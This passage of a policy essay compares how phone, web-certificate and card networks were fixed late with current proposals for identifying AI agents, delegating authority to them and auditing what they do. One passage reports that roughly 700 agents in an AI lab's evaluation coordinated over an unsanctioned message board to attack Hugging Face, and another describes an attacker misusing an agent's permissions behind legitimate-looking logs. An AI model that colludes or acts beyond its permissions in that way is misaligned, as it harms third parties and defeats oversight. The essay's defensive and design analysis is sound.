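It is harder to say whether the system has reduced unwanted calls. YouMail's *U.S. Robocalls Continue Upward Trend as Consumers Received More Than 4.3 Billion* (2026) estimates 48.7 billion robocalls in the twelve months to July 2026, and TMCnet reported about 50 billion for 2022. Roughly half of the recent calls were probably wanted, such as payment reminders. The FCC (2023) reports a larger fall in complaints to the regulator, from about 193,000 in 2019 to 119,000 in 2022, but about half of that fall came by 2020, before the deadline. Call-blocking tools also changed over these years, so neither set of figures shows the effect of signatures alone. *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026) describes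 companies' adherence as inconsistent at times and the results as uneven.

Signatures have probably done more to help investigators find the responsible company. The originating company had signed about 65% of the suspect calls that the industry traced back to their source, according to figures the telecoms firm ZipDX gave the FCC. ZipDX also found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed, although the regulator's database lists nearly 11,000 companies.

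The regulator can remove a company from that database and order the others to refuse its calls. Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, reports that the regulator did this to eight companies in November 2026 and has removed more than 1,400 since January 2025. Removal doesn't always keep a company out, because it may have a second registration under an affiliate's or owner's name. STI-GA (2026), the body that governs the signing scheme, describes a review that identified only 52 companies for possible removal from the scheme and led to only a few removals.

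### Public logs of web certificates

A web certificate lets a browser check that it has reached, say, a bank's real website. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a browser accepts them from any authority on its list. One careless or hacked authority can therefore issue a false certificate for almost any site, and the site's owner may never find out. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and obtained false certificates for Google's sites, among others. DigiCert, a larger authority, describes this attack as the background to the present system.

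Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs, which return signed receipts. Browsers check for these receipts before accepting the certificate. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't request. Hackers can still obtain a false certificate, but using it now leaves a public trace.

Chrome introduced the requirement in stages, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency* page. From January 2015 it applied only to "extended validation" certificates, a premium type, which lost their premium status if they were not logged. In June 2016 Chrome began to reject unlogged new certificates from a single authority, Symantec. The rule was then extended to every new public certificate issued after 30 April 2018. Apple followed in October of that year. Firefox did not enforce it until February 2025, when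 Keeler (2025) announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* that version 135 would reject unlogged certificates. Firefox for Android followed with version 145, according to the *Certificate Transparency* page on MDN, Mozilla's guide for web developers.

Certificates issued before May 2018 were exempt, but none could last more than 39 months, so they had all expired by the middle of 2021. All the main browsers now reject unlogged certificates, so nearly all public sites that work in them must use logged ones. Site owners had to do almost nothing because, as Google notes, virtually all certificate authorities log certificates by default. Keeler told owners that a site that worked in Chrome and Safari should also work in Firefox.

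Strict enforcement causes accidents. SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED* (2023) describes a week in which browsers rejected more than 150,000 new certificates from a dozen authorities, and advises site owners to replace them.

The system also gives Google a lot of power. Firefox takes its list of trusted logs from the one Google keeps for Chrome, according to Keeler. Other applications have used Chrome's list without permission, and some stopped working when Google updated it. Google has since moved to stop the main software libraries from relying on the list.

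### Moving the cost of card fraud

A magnetic stripe on a payment card holds fixed data, which a thief can copy onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copy of old data is useless at a chip terminal. French banks had moved to chips by the early 1990s. Americans knew about the weakness and a working remedy for the next two decades, but chip cards and the terminals that read them are little use without each other, so banks and shops each had reason to wait for the other.

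Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks, rather than Congress, ended this stand-off by changing their own rules. Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit copy in a shop. After that, the loss fell on the side that had not adopted chips. If the card had a chip and the shop's terminal could not read it, the shop's bank became liable and normally passed the cost on to the shop. If both sides had upgraded, the issuing bank still paid.

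Shops didn't have to buy chip terminals, but most did. Visa counted 392,000 US merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million, or about 80% of storefronts, in March 2019. It also reported that counterfeit fraud at the shops that had upgraded was 87% lower than before the change. Petrol stations took the longest to upgrade. Pumps are expensive to replace, and the card networks postponed the date for them from 2017 to 2020 and then to April 2021.

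Some of the fraud moved online, where buyers type in the card number and the chip isn't used. The Federal Reserve found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total losses rose by about $400 million in the year after the change. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the move from shops explains only part of the increase in remote fraud, and nobody knows how much fraud there would have been without chips.

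### Costs, gatekeepers and partial adoption

The table puts the four cases side by side. The dates for when people knew of each gap are the latest plausible ones.

| | Source addresses | Caller identity | Certificate logs | Chip cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known | 1989 | 2010 | 2011 | Early 1990s |
| Remedy | Recommendation in 2000 | Legal deadline in 2021 | Chrome's rule for all new certificates in 2018 | Liability shift in 2015 |
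| Who could compel adoption | Nobody | Congress and the FCC | Browser makers | Card networks, through contracts |
| Latest coverage found | At most three quarters of tested networks (2019) | 54.8% of calls (August 2026) | Nearly all public certificates that work in the main browsers | About 80% of US storefronts (2019) |
| Who pays | Network operators | Phone companies | Certificate authorities and log operators | Banks for cards, shops for terminals |
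| Who gains | Victims on other networks | People who receive calls | Site owners and visitors | Whoever would have borne the loss |

Coverage is highest in networks that had a gatekeeper, meaning a party whose approval others needed. Certificate authorities cannot sell certificates that Chrome rejects, and few shops can do without Visa. But the power to compel is not enough on its own. The FCC can compel by law, yet coverage has reached only about half of calls.

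The difference is partly that a browser can check every certificate for receipts and reject a bad one immediately. The FCC usually learns of a false A-level attestation after the call, and then has to investigate one company at a time.

Browser makers could also refuse noncompliant certificates without showing many visitors an error, because almost every authority complied by default by the time Chrome's rule covered them all. If phone companies refused all unsigned calls today, they would drop about 45% of calls, many of them legitimate and some urgent. The FCC has therefore proposed a narrower rule, under which companies would block unsigned calls that reach them over internet connections, with exceptions for emergency calls. A threat to refuse noncompliant traffic becomes more credible as more of the network complies, which is a good reason to introduce a requirement in stages, as Google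 did.

The card networks got people to adopt a remedy another way, by placing the loss on the party that could have prevented it and letting that party decide whether a terminal was worth the price. The FCC has proposed something similar for telephone calls, with a base fine of $1,000 for each call that a company grades improperly. This approach requires records that identify the responsible party before liability can be assigned. A card network can assign each loss because it can see whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal read it. The victim of a forged packet usually can't tell which network let it out, and so can't hold that network liable.

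Partial adoption helped much more in some cases than in others. A shop that installed a chip terminal cut its own fraud at once, whatever other shops did. Chrome protected its own users for nearly seven years before Firefox followed. Signed calls are useful even while many others are unsigned, because a signature gives investigators a company to ask, although a missing signature means very little. Partial adoption helps least with source-address filters, since most of their benefit comes only when nearly every network has one.

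Partial adoption also leaves gaps for people who want to avoid the rule. Scammers moved to old telephone lines, card thieves moved online, and attackers look for networks without filters. A planner who expects to correct a system late should ask where abusers will move once most users comply, and whether that gap can be closed.

The successful repairs were also easier because some parts of the networks wore out or expired. Banks replace cards every few years anyway, and old certificates lapsed within 39 months, so each replacement could follow the new rule. Petrol pumps and old telephone switches last much longer, and they account for much of the delay in their networks. This supports using credentials that expire, even where the designers don't yet know what they will want to change.

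These cases suggest that late correction can work when someone can easily refuse non-compliant users at the point of use, and when the people who pay for the change also gain from it or would otherwise bear the loss. Recommendations and goodwill have achieved much less.

### Limits of four cases

These four networks are a selective sample. They are well documented, partly because people fought over them. The sample leaves out networks where nobody found a plausible remedy, and networks where the missing identity did so little harm that nobody tried to add it. The cases also don't show whether building in identity from the start would have been better. An internet that checked every sender might have spread more slowly or made anonymous speech harder.

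Four cases are also too few to separate causes that occur together. Certificate logs had a strong gatekeeper and were nearly free for site owners, so either feature could explain much of their success. Two of the cases are specific to the US, where the regulator and the card networks had powers that their counterparts elsewhere may lack.

Late correction could be harder for AI agents than for any of these networks. Phone companies have 24 hours to answer a traceback request and two days to block a company the FCC has expelled. An agent could make thousands of purchases in that time. Chips work because they are hard to copy, but agents are software, and anyone who copies one may also copy the keys stored with it. An operator barred from running agents could restart the same ones under another name, probably more easily than a phone company can set up an affiliate.

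The concentration of the AI industry could make correction easier. If a few model companies supply most agents, they could impose a requirement almost as quickly as the browser makers did. But browser makers mostly set rules for other firms, the certificate authorities, while model companies would set rules for their own products and customers. They would also have no control over operators who run freely downloadable models on their own computers. Websites and payment companies could refuse those operators' agents, but only once enough legitimate agents carried identifiers that they could do so without losing many customers.

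## Choosing how agents are identified

Before websites can ask agents for identifiers, someone has to decide what an identifier names, who vouches for it, what the other party to a transaction sees, and how to revoke it. Several groups proposed answers in 2026, but only some of their choices would be easy to change later.

### What the identifier names

An identifier on the printer order could have named the shopping agent's software, such as its model and version. That would have helped a website block a faulty release, but it would not have shown whose money was at stake. The identifier could also have named the running instance (the copy of the software that placed the order), the principal, or the whole delegation chain from the office owner to the shopping agent.

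Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use an invented case in *How to Count AIs* to show how complicated identifying agents can get. In 2030, a householder taps "yes" when an AI assistant offers to speed up the home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents to probe nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. It isn't clear how many agents there were. The assistant and its copies could count as one because they began identical, or as eighteen because each had its own task and memory.

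Arbel and colleagues use this case to distinguish thin identity from thick identity. Thin identity connects each action of an AI system to the human principal behind it, much as banks must know which customer is behind a payment. Thick identity identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals, so that the law could reward or punish it directly.

They think thin identity is necessary but not enough. A principal may be bankrupt, dead or abroad, and even a careful one cannot watch every decision an agent makes. They compare relying on thin identity alone to having a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's murders but not the employee. If the law is to deter agents as well as people, each penalty has to reach the right agent.

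Their solution is the A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. It can act only when an AI presents the company's digital certificate, so every action can be traced to the owners. They expect thick identity to follow from property. AIs that control a company's money and computing power would share that control only with AIs that have the same goals, and companies that chose badly would run out of resources.

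This is a prediction about how a market of AI-run companies would settle, and no such market exists yet. A registry can already check that a legal person stands behind an agent, but nobody can reliably check that eighteen copies share a stable goal. If identifiers depended on thick identity today, every system that read them would rely on a guess about which copies share a goal. Thin identity, which only links an agent to a legal person, needs much less foresight, for the same reason that number plates did in 1903.

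Thin identity will still meet resistance. Arbel and colleagues point out that even honest users would prefer their agents to be hard to trace, because a traceable agent exposes them to liability.

Both the company and the individual agents mattered in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation had coordinated over an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face only needs to identify OpenAI to seek compensation. But stopping such an attack, or finding out why the other 500 or so agents did not take part, requires telling the agents apart.

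### Copies, splits and mergers

Digital identity usually depends on a secret key, so copying an agent along with its key produces two agents with the same identity. A website's operator then cannot tell which of them placed an order.

When an agent splits, someone has to decide what each part inherits. Suppose the owner's agent splits into one that books travel and one that buys office supplies. Both have the same history, but only the second should keep the permission to buy printers. Mergers are even harder. If an agent that may spend £300 for the owner merges with one that may spend £5,000 for her accountant, the combined agent must not spend the accountant's money on the owner's printer.

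Hadfield and colleagues want a protocol that tracks the genealogy of agents and their authorizations over time. One way would be to give every copy its own key and a record of its parent, and to attach permissions to each grant of authority instead of to the agent. The merged agent would then hold two separate grants. This scheme would still work if people later changed their minds about which copies count as one agent, because the records would show how the copies are related. However, it would require a very large number of identifiers, most of them for agents that last a few seconds.

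### Who vouches for it

The simplest arrangement is for an agent's operator to vouch for it. Under Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key that shows who operates it. Websites could then detect bots that falsely use the names of well-known ones, but the signature would give them no information about the user.

Governments could vouch for users through national ID systems, but those systems were not built for this purpose. At a webinar on 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, rated how well existing infrastructure provides the information a government service would need, according to Biometric Update.

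| What the service needs to know | Rating |
|---|---|
| Who is approving the action | Strong |
| On whose behalf the agent acts | Partial |
| Whether a person may represent a company | Weak |
| Whether this action falls within the agent's authority | "To be built" |

These ratings are one specialist's judgements, and countries vary. Finland, for example, already has a service that lets websites check in real time whether someone may act for another person or organisation. But the order of the ratings is plausible, and it is a problem for accountability. The office owner's dispute is about the last row. Everyone agrees that she wanted a printer, but nobody can show which printers her agent was allowed to buy. Eichholtzer said that every grant of authority should record, among other things, the principal, the permitted acts and their limits, and whether the agent may delegate further.

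The World Bank is working on agent identity with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, which launched a focus group on the subject in July 2026 with the backing of 54 governments. Standards bodies usually wait for a market to mature, but Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's security study group, said they could not wait this time because agents already act without verifiable identity or proof of authority. The focus group can't issue binding standards, only drafts for other bodies to adopt, so any mistakes from starting too early should be easy to correct.

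Whoever vouches for agents' identities becomes the scheme's root of trust, the party that all the other checks depend on. DigiNotar, a certificate authority, was one such root. Browser makers could drop it after hackers broke into it because they already accepted certificates from many other authorities.

### From registration to a name

The August 2026 workshop behind the article by Hadfield and colleagues produced a fairly detailed design for a pseudonymous identifier, which shows that someone is responsible for an agent but reveals who that is only through a set procedure. Here is how it might work for the printer.

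Before its shopping agent starts running, the price-comparison firm registers the agent with a third-party registry and provides the firm's legal identity. The registry issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In existing login standards, "pairwise" means that each website receives a different identifier for the same user, so two websites cannot match their records by comparing identifiers.

The firm also files an agent profile, which lists the models the agent uses, the tests they have been through and the company that provides the agent. The profile names the principal, states what the agent may do and who approved it, and may include details such as the agent's purpose.

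When the agent places the order, the seller can ignore its identity, confirm that it has a valid identifier, or ask for particular parts of its profile. For a £240 printer, most sellers would probably only check for a valid identifier. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter requirements for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials, just as people need ID to open an account but not to pay in cash.

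After the printer breaks, the owner finds the identifier on her order and takes it to the registry. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive data in escrow and disclose some or all of it only after the agent has caused harm and normal legal procedures have been followed. The owner then learns that the comparison firm ran the agent, and she can claim against the firm.

Hadfield and colleagues say the design needs no new law or government body because companies could begin with existing and proposed standards. That makes it quick to try, but it also means nobody has to register until enough websites ask for identifiers.

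The printer case exposes some gaps. The shopping agent works for a different customer on every job, so an entry made at registration can name the firm but not the customers. A separate record has to supply the rest of the delegation chain. A court order would also cost far more than the printer. A registry could avoid that cost by forwarding small complaints to the firm without revealing its name, and disclosing the name only if the firm failed to answer. Hadfield and colleagues also don't set out a procedure for revoking an identifier, which would matter as soon as someone misused one.

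### Extending the standards that exist

Many identity specialists would prefer to extend the systems that already control access to software. In February 2026 the NCCoE, the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST, sought views on this in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Its questions included how organisations might identify agents and which metadata is essential.

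The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* in the Identiverse conference programme. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, said that more people favoured adapting existing standards than making a more radical break. His remarks in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) don't include a count. Many of the respondents probably build or sell systems based on the existing standards, so their preference is weak evidence that those standards are adequate.

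They favour giving agents delegated credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes a different practice as common, in which people give agents their own passwords. A website then can't tell the agent from the user, and the user can't show which of them did what. With a delegated credential, the owner logs in to, for example, an office-supply site herself and asks it to issue her agent a token, a digital pass that sets out what the agent may do and until when. The main standard for this, OAuth 2.0, is already widely used. Another standard, SPIFFE, gives each piece of running software its own identity.

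Some tokens work for anyone who holds them, like cash. NIST recommends tying a token to a secret key, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Newer standards allow more exact permissions, so the owner's token could in principle authorize the purchase of one new printer for up to £300. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry this information along the delegation chain so that authority shrinks at each step. If the shopping agent had received such a token, the condition about refurbished goods would have been harder to lose.

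Delegated credentials suit a company that runs its own agents, because the same company can issue the credentials and check them. NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are harder, since a shop has little control over an agent that someone else built. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, told NIST that people expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. The October 2025 white paper from its community group, which it describes as a call to look deeper into the problem, may also be preliminary.

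*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), written for NIST and released in October 2026, sets out ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), each agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It is taking comments on a rolling basis, with no deadline, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (US agencies now call AI "super intelligence", or SI).

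### Trusted Agent Delegation

Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the proof-of-human credential World ID, start with the problems websites face. Their example in Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026) is Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. When one client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove who authorized it, because it dealt only with Ezra. When a bank catches one client guessing passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three.

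The Trusted Agent Delegation framework appeared on 5 November 2026. It lets a website choose among four levels of user identification according to risk. At the lowest level, the site learns nothing about the user and can judge only the agent. The "session" level lets the site block one session without affecting the agent's other users, and the "account" level lets it recognise the same user on later visits. For high-risk actions, the "unique" level requires an identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID.

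In return, operators have to police their users by acting on websites' reports of abusive users, much as email providers act on reports of spam. Cloudflare plans to require evidence of this before it grants an agent verified status.

Both companies have an interest in the outcome. Tools for Humanity's own credential would qualify for the highest level, and Cloudflare decides which agents receive its verified status. They have invited others to join a working group and plan to take well-defined problems to the IETF, but have given no timetable.

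| | Pseudonymous identifier | Delegated credential | Trusted Agent Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | An agent tied to a legal person | An agent and what it may do | An agent and, if required, a session, account or person |
| Who vouches | A third-party registry | The website or company that grants access | The operator or a third party |
| What a counterparty sees | As much of the profile as it needs and may query | The agent's permissions | An identifier that fits the risk |
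| How access ends | No procedure specified | The credential expires or its issuer withdraws it | The operator acts against the user, or the site blocks a session or account |

The designs could be used together. A shop could check a delegated credential to see what an agent is allowed to do, and a registry to find out who is responsible if the agent exceeds that authority.

### The privacy objection

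An agent might book a clinic appointment, look for a divorce lawyer and pay a union subscription in one afternoon. If it carries an identifier, someone may be able to link these actions into a record of its user's life. Number plates already allow something similar for car journeys, but those journeys cover far less of what a person does.

Hadfield and colleagues take this risk seriously, and their main response is pseudonymity. It protects users fairly well from a single curious seller, who sees an identifier instead of a name, but less well from several sellers who share their records. Even if each seller receives a different identifier, they can match the user's delivery address and card number, and an unusual agent profile could also reveal who the user is. These pairwise identifiers help most when an agent is only reading something, such as medical advice, but then the website has little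 reason to ask for an identifier.

The registry is a bigger worry because, if sellers have to query it before each sale, its operator can see where every agent shops. A credential that sellers can check without contacting the issuer avoids this. Eichholtzer compares such a credential to a sealed letter of authority. But a seller who never contacts the issuer won't know if the issuer has revoked the credential, so it needs to expire quickly.

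Even a registry that never sees a purchase holds the link between identifiers and names, which thieves might steal. One protection is to split that link between two bodies, so that one knows which account an identifier belongs to, the other knows whose account it is, and neither could name a user alone. This would stop a thief who broke into only one, but not a government that could order both to cooperate. A legislature could also widen the grounds for disclosure after millions of people had registered. The most dependable safeguard is to delete links once the time for bringing a claim has passed.

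Rejecting identifiers would not leave users anonymous, however. Many already give agents their passwords, which exposes far more than a pseudonym would. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity says that some websites have responded to agents by locking them out, and that demanding more data from users instead erodes privacy. Websites can solve some of their problems without identifying users. Cloudflare points to MOLE, an emerging protocol that limits the number of requests from an agent and does not need an identifier for each user.

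The privacy objection is therefore strong against a single permanent identifier for every purpose, but weaker against temporary pseudonyms for actions that could harm someone.

### How an identifier ends

Whom revocation affects depends on what the identifier names. If several copies of an agent share a key, revoking it stops them all, including those that did nothing wrong. If each copy has its own key, a website can stop one, but the agent's operator can start another. Stopping the operator requires an identifier that person can't replace, which brings back the privacy problem.

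Revoking an agent's authority also has to revoke any authority it has passed on to other agents. If the office owner cancels her agent's permission to shop, the shopping agent should lose its permission too, even though she has never heard of it. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that US agencies have completed recommendations on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, but these are for federal agencies and their cloud providers, not for shopping agents run by strangers.

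Expiry is the simplest remedy because nobody has to tell others that a credential should no longer be trusted. Suppose a thief steals an agent's credential and its key, then makes a purchase every ten seconds. A credential that lasts a day allows up to 8,640 purchases, and one that lasts five minutes allows up to 30. The drawback is that agents must keep renewing their credentials, so a short failure at the issuer could stop every agent that relies on it.

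### Which choices last

The table applies the four questions about undoing a decision to the main choices. The entries are rough judgements based on how the designs work, since none has been in use for long.

| Choice | How soon an error would show | Harm while it lasts | Time to correct | Control cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit identified | Slowly, through disputes over copied or merged agents | Claims and bans reach the wrong party | Years | High, because websites organise their records around it |
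| Root of trust | At once in an outage, slowly if an issuer is careless | Every agent it vouched for becomes suspect | Weeks with several issuers, years with one | Low with several issuers, high with one |
| Linkability across sites | Slowly, because users can't see websites comparing records | Users lose privacy permanently | Past records may never disappear | No payment fully repairs it |
| Metadata fields | When a dispute turns on a missing field | Some disputes stay unresolved | Months | Low if older software ignores new fields |
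| Credential lifetime | Soon, through thefts or failed renewals | Roughly what a thief can do before expiry | Days | Low, because issuers can change a setting |

Of these choices, linkability has the largest difference in how easily each option can be reversed. A website that starts with separate pseudonyms can ask for a persistent identifier later if fraud turns out to be worse than expected, but one that starts with persistent identifiers can't recall the records it has already shared, even if it stops collecting them. Under uncertainty, this favours starting with pseudonyms, even if fraud is somewhat higher for a while.

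Having several issuers keeps the root of trust flexible, but websites are unlikely to accept several unless designers require it from the start. Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week. Each addition makes it more convenient for a website to rely on that list alone.

The choice of what to identify is harder to leave open, because a website has to attach its records to something. Using separate fields for the instance, the operator and the grant of authority at least avoids combining them in one number. But even optional fields can become required in practice once large shops begin to reject agents that leave them blank.

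### Whether an agent must declare itself

All these designs assume that agents will identify themselves. The leading US case on whether they must, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, has not settled the question.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (a short label in each web request) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant away from Amazon's site while the case continued.

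The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" gains access to a computer without authorization, and the court held that the assistant is a tool and not a person. Comet runs on the user's device, which exchanges data directly with Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions but never contact Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser.

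The judges kept the ruling narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and noted that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. A court might also rule differently on an agent that contacts websites from its operator's servers.

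Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues in an amended form. On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of it but let Amazon proceed with claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

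The appeals court has neither required agents to declare themselves nor given them a general right to stay hidden. For now, a shop can use its terms of service to require agents to identify themselves. But to enforce those terms, the shop has to detect the agents that break them, and it may then have to sue its own customers.

The case also shows why an agent's maker might prefer not to identify it, since Amazon wanted the label so it could block the assistant. Bryan Becker of Cloudflare expects that if websites block agents that follow the rules, people will switch to agents that don't. Agents are more likely to identify themselves honestly if doing so lets them do things that anonymous agents can't, such as complete a purchase without extra checks.

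## Choosing what agents must record

Someone who is unsure about a design can often wait and lose little. Waiting to record is riskier, because a company can delete surplus records but nobody can recover what no system recorded. Recording is therefore the cautious choice for agents. It keeps both options open, as leaving the land alone did in the land-development example.

Records can easily end up with gaps. Stytch, which provides login systems to other companies, keeps a record of each login event for 30 days, according to Stytch's *Event Logs*. Customers who need the records for longer can have them copied to their own systems, but Stytch's *Event Log Streaming* warns that a customer who switches the copying off and then on again receives only new events. A customer who notices the gap after 30 days can no longer recover the missing records.

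The argument for recording early has one large exception. If someone steals a record, the company can delete its own copy but not the stolen one. An agent's records may include medical questions, bank details and unfinished contracts, which cannot be made private again once a thief has them. The case for recording early is therefore strongest for records that reveal little. For more sensitive records, it depends on who holds them, who can read them and how long they are kept.

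### Logging and auditing

Most software already keeps logs, which its operators use to find faults. By contrast, an audit record describes an agent's action and the authority behind it in a form that an outsider can check without trusting the operator.

Mirja Kühlewind of the telecoms company Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT propose a way to produce such records across many companies. They wrote the proposal, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), for the IETF. They argue that existing logs capture isolated events, such as "payment executed", without linking them to what the user wanted or who approved the payment. In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The request passed through the user's agent, a booking agency's and an airline's, and the user can't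 tell which of them was at fault.

An accurate log can still mislead investigators. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes guidance that six national cyber agencies published in May 2026. In one scenario, an attacker tricks a component into misusing an agent's excessive permissions. Because the agent acts under a trusted identity, the system produces "audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection". The log correctly identifies the agent, but an investigator also needs to know who prompted the action and whether the agent had authority for it.

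### Which events, and under what authority

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types of record. The right-hand column applies them to the office owner's printer.

| Record | What it captures | In the printer purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | The owner asks for a printer for up to £300, not refurbished |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and with what limits | Her agent hands the job to the shopping agent, with or without the condition |
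| Authorization transition | Changes in permission, such as a new approval or an expiry | Any later change to her £300 limit |
| Action | What an agent did, recorded where it took effect | The seller receives an order for a refurbished printer at £240 |

The delegation record would settle most of this dispute. If it includes the condition, the comparison firm's agent ignored an instruction. If the condition appears in the interaction record but not in the delegation record, the owner's agent dropped it. Most logs are little more than action records, which are consistent with both explanations.

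Every record includes a trace identifier shared across the whole job and a reference to the event that led to it. It also identifies the acting agent and the party it was acting for. An investigator can therefore start from the order and follow the references back to the owner's request. The agents pass these identifiers along with their ordinary web requests or access tokens, so no central body has to match the records. But the trail breaks if even one participant drops the identifier.

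Biometric Update reports that Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov is concerned about a related gap in current systems, where an agent can prove it logged in with a valid passkey but nobody has verified the specific task it was supposed to do. Proof of login would not settle an owner's dispute about that task.

Someone still has to decide which events to record. Recording every step is simplest, but most steps, such as opening a web page to compare prices, will never matter. A reasonable minimum would be every transfer of authority and every action that spends money, discloses personal data, deletes something or binds someone to a contract. Agents should also record refusals, since a customer may have lost money because an agent declined to act. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want to record the rarer case in which an agent should have asked a person for approval and didn't.

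If the list of required records leaves out an event type, a developer can add it within weeks, but only for future actions. Investigators will still lack those records for every dispute that began earlier. It therefore makes sense to start with a somewhat longer list than seems necessary and shorten it once some records have proved useless.

### Who holds the record

The comparison firm in the printer dispute could have edited its own log. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that the records an agent keeps of itself are useful for monitoring, but they don't think such records can settle a dispute with an outsider. In their design, the user's system, each agent and each outside service record their own part, and an agent's records are stored separately from the agent. The seller's system, for instance, would record the order as it arrived, even if the shopping agent reported something different.

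They also allow a cheaper arrangement in which each agent stores its own records and sends copies to the agents it deals with. This needs no new institution, but it requires more trust in whoever runs the agents. It might be enough for the purchase of a £240 printer. If the owner's agent signed the instructions and the shopping agent signed a receipt for them, each side would hold evidence that the other couldn't later alter.

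How much a rule-maker can demand also depends on the relationship between the parties. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can order them all to keep records. In the second, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, which could include a duty to keep records. In the third, agents meet strangers on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. The owner's purchase is closest to the third. About the only pressure her agent can apply is to refuse to deal with a shopping agent that won't sign a receipt.

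Moving records to an independent holder later is fairly easy, because old and new stores can run side by side. But the move doesn't make records more trustworthy if a company has already had years to edit them.

### Making tampering evident

An independent holder is less necessary if outsiders can tell when someone has changed a record. The standard tool for this is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing even one comma produces a different fingerprint, and with a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

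In a hash chain, the software computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. The table uses invented three-character fingerprints. Real ones are much longer, often 64 characters.

| Entry | Computed from | Original fingerprint | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Owner asks for a printer up to £300, not refurbished | Entry 1 | 4f1 | 4f1 |
| 2. Her agent passes on the job with both conditions | Entry 2 and the fingerprint of entry 1 | b82 | 0c7 |
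| 3. Shopping agent orders a refurbished printer for £240 | Entry 3 and the fingerprint of entry 2 | 9d5 | e36 |

If the comparison firm deletes the condition about refurbished goods from entry 2, the fingerprint of entry 2 changes from b82 to 0c7 and no longer matches the one used for entry 3. The firm can make the chain consistent again by recomputing entry 3, but the chain then ends in e36 instead of 9d5. Anyone who kept the original ending can see that something has changed.

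A hash chain therefore gives little protection against the firm that holds all of it, unless somebody outside the firm has a copy of the latest fingerprint. A transparency log can hold that copy. It works like the public logs of web certificates and never removes an entry.

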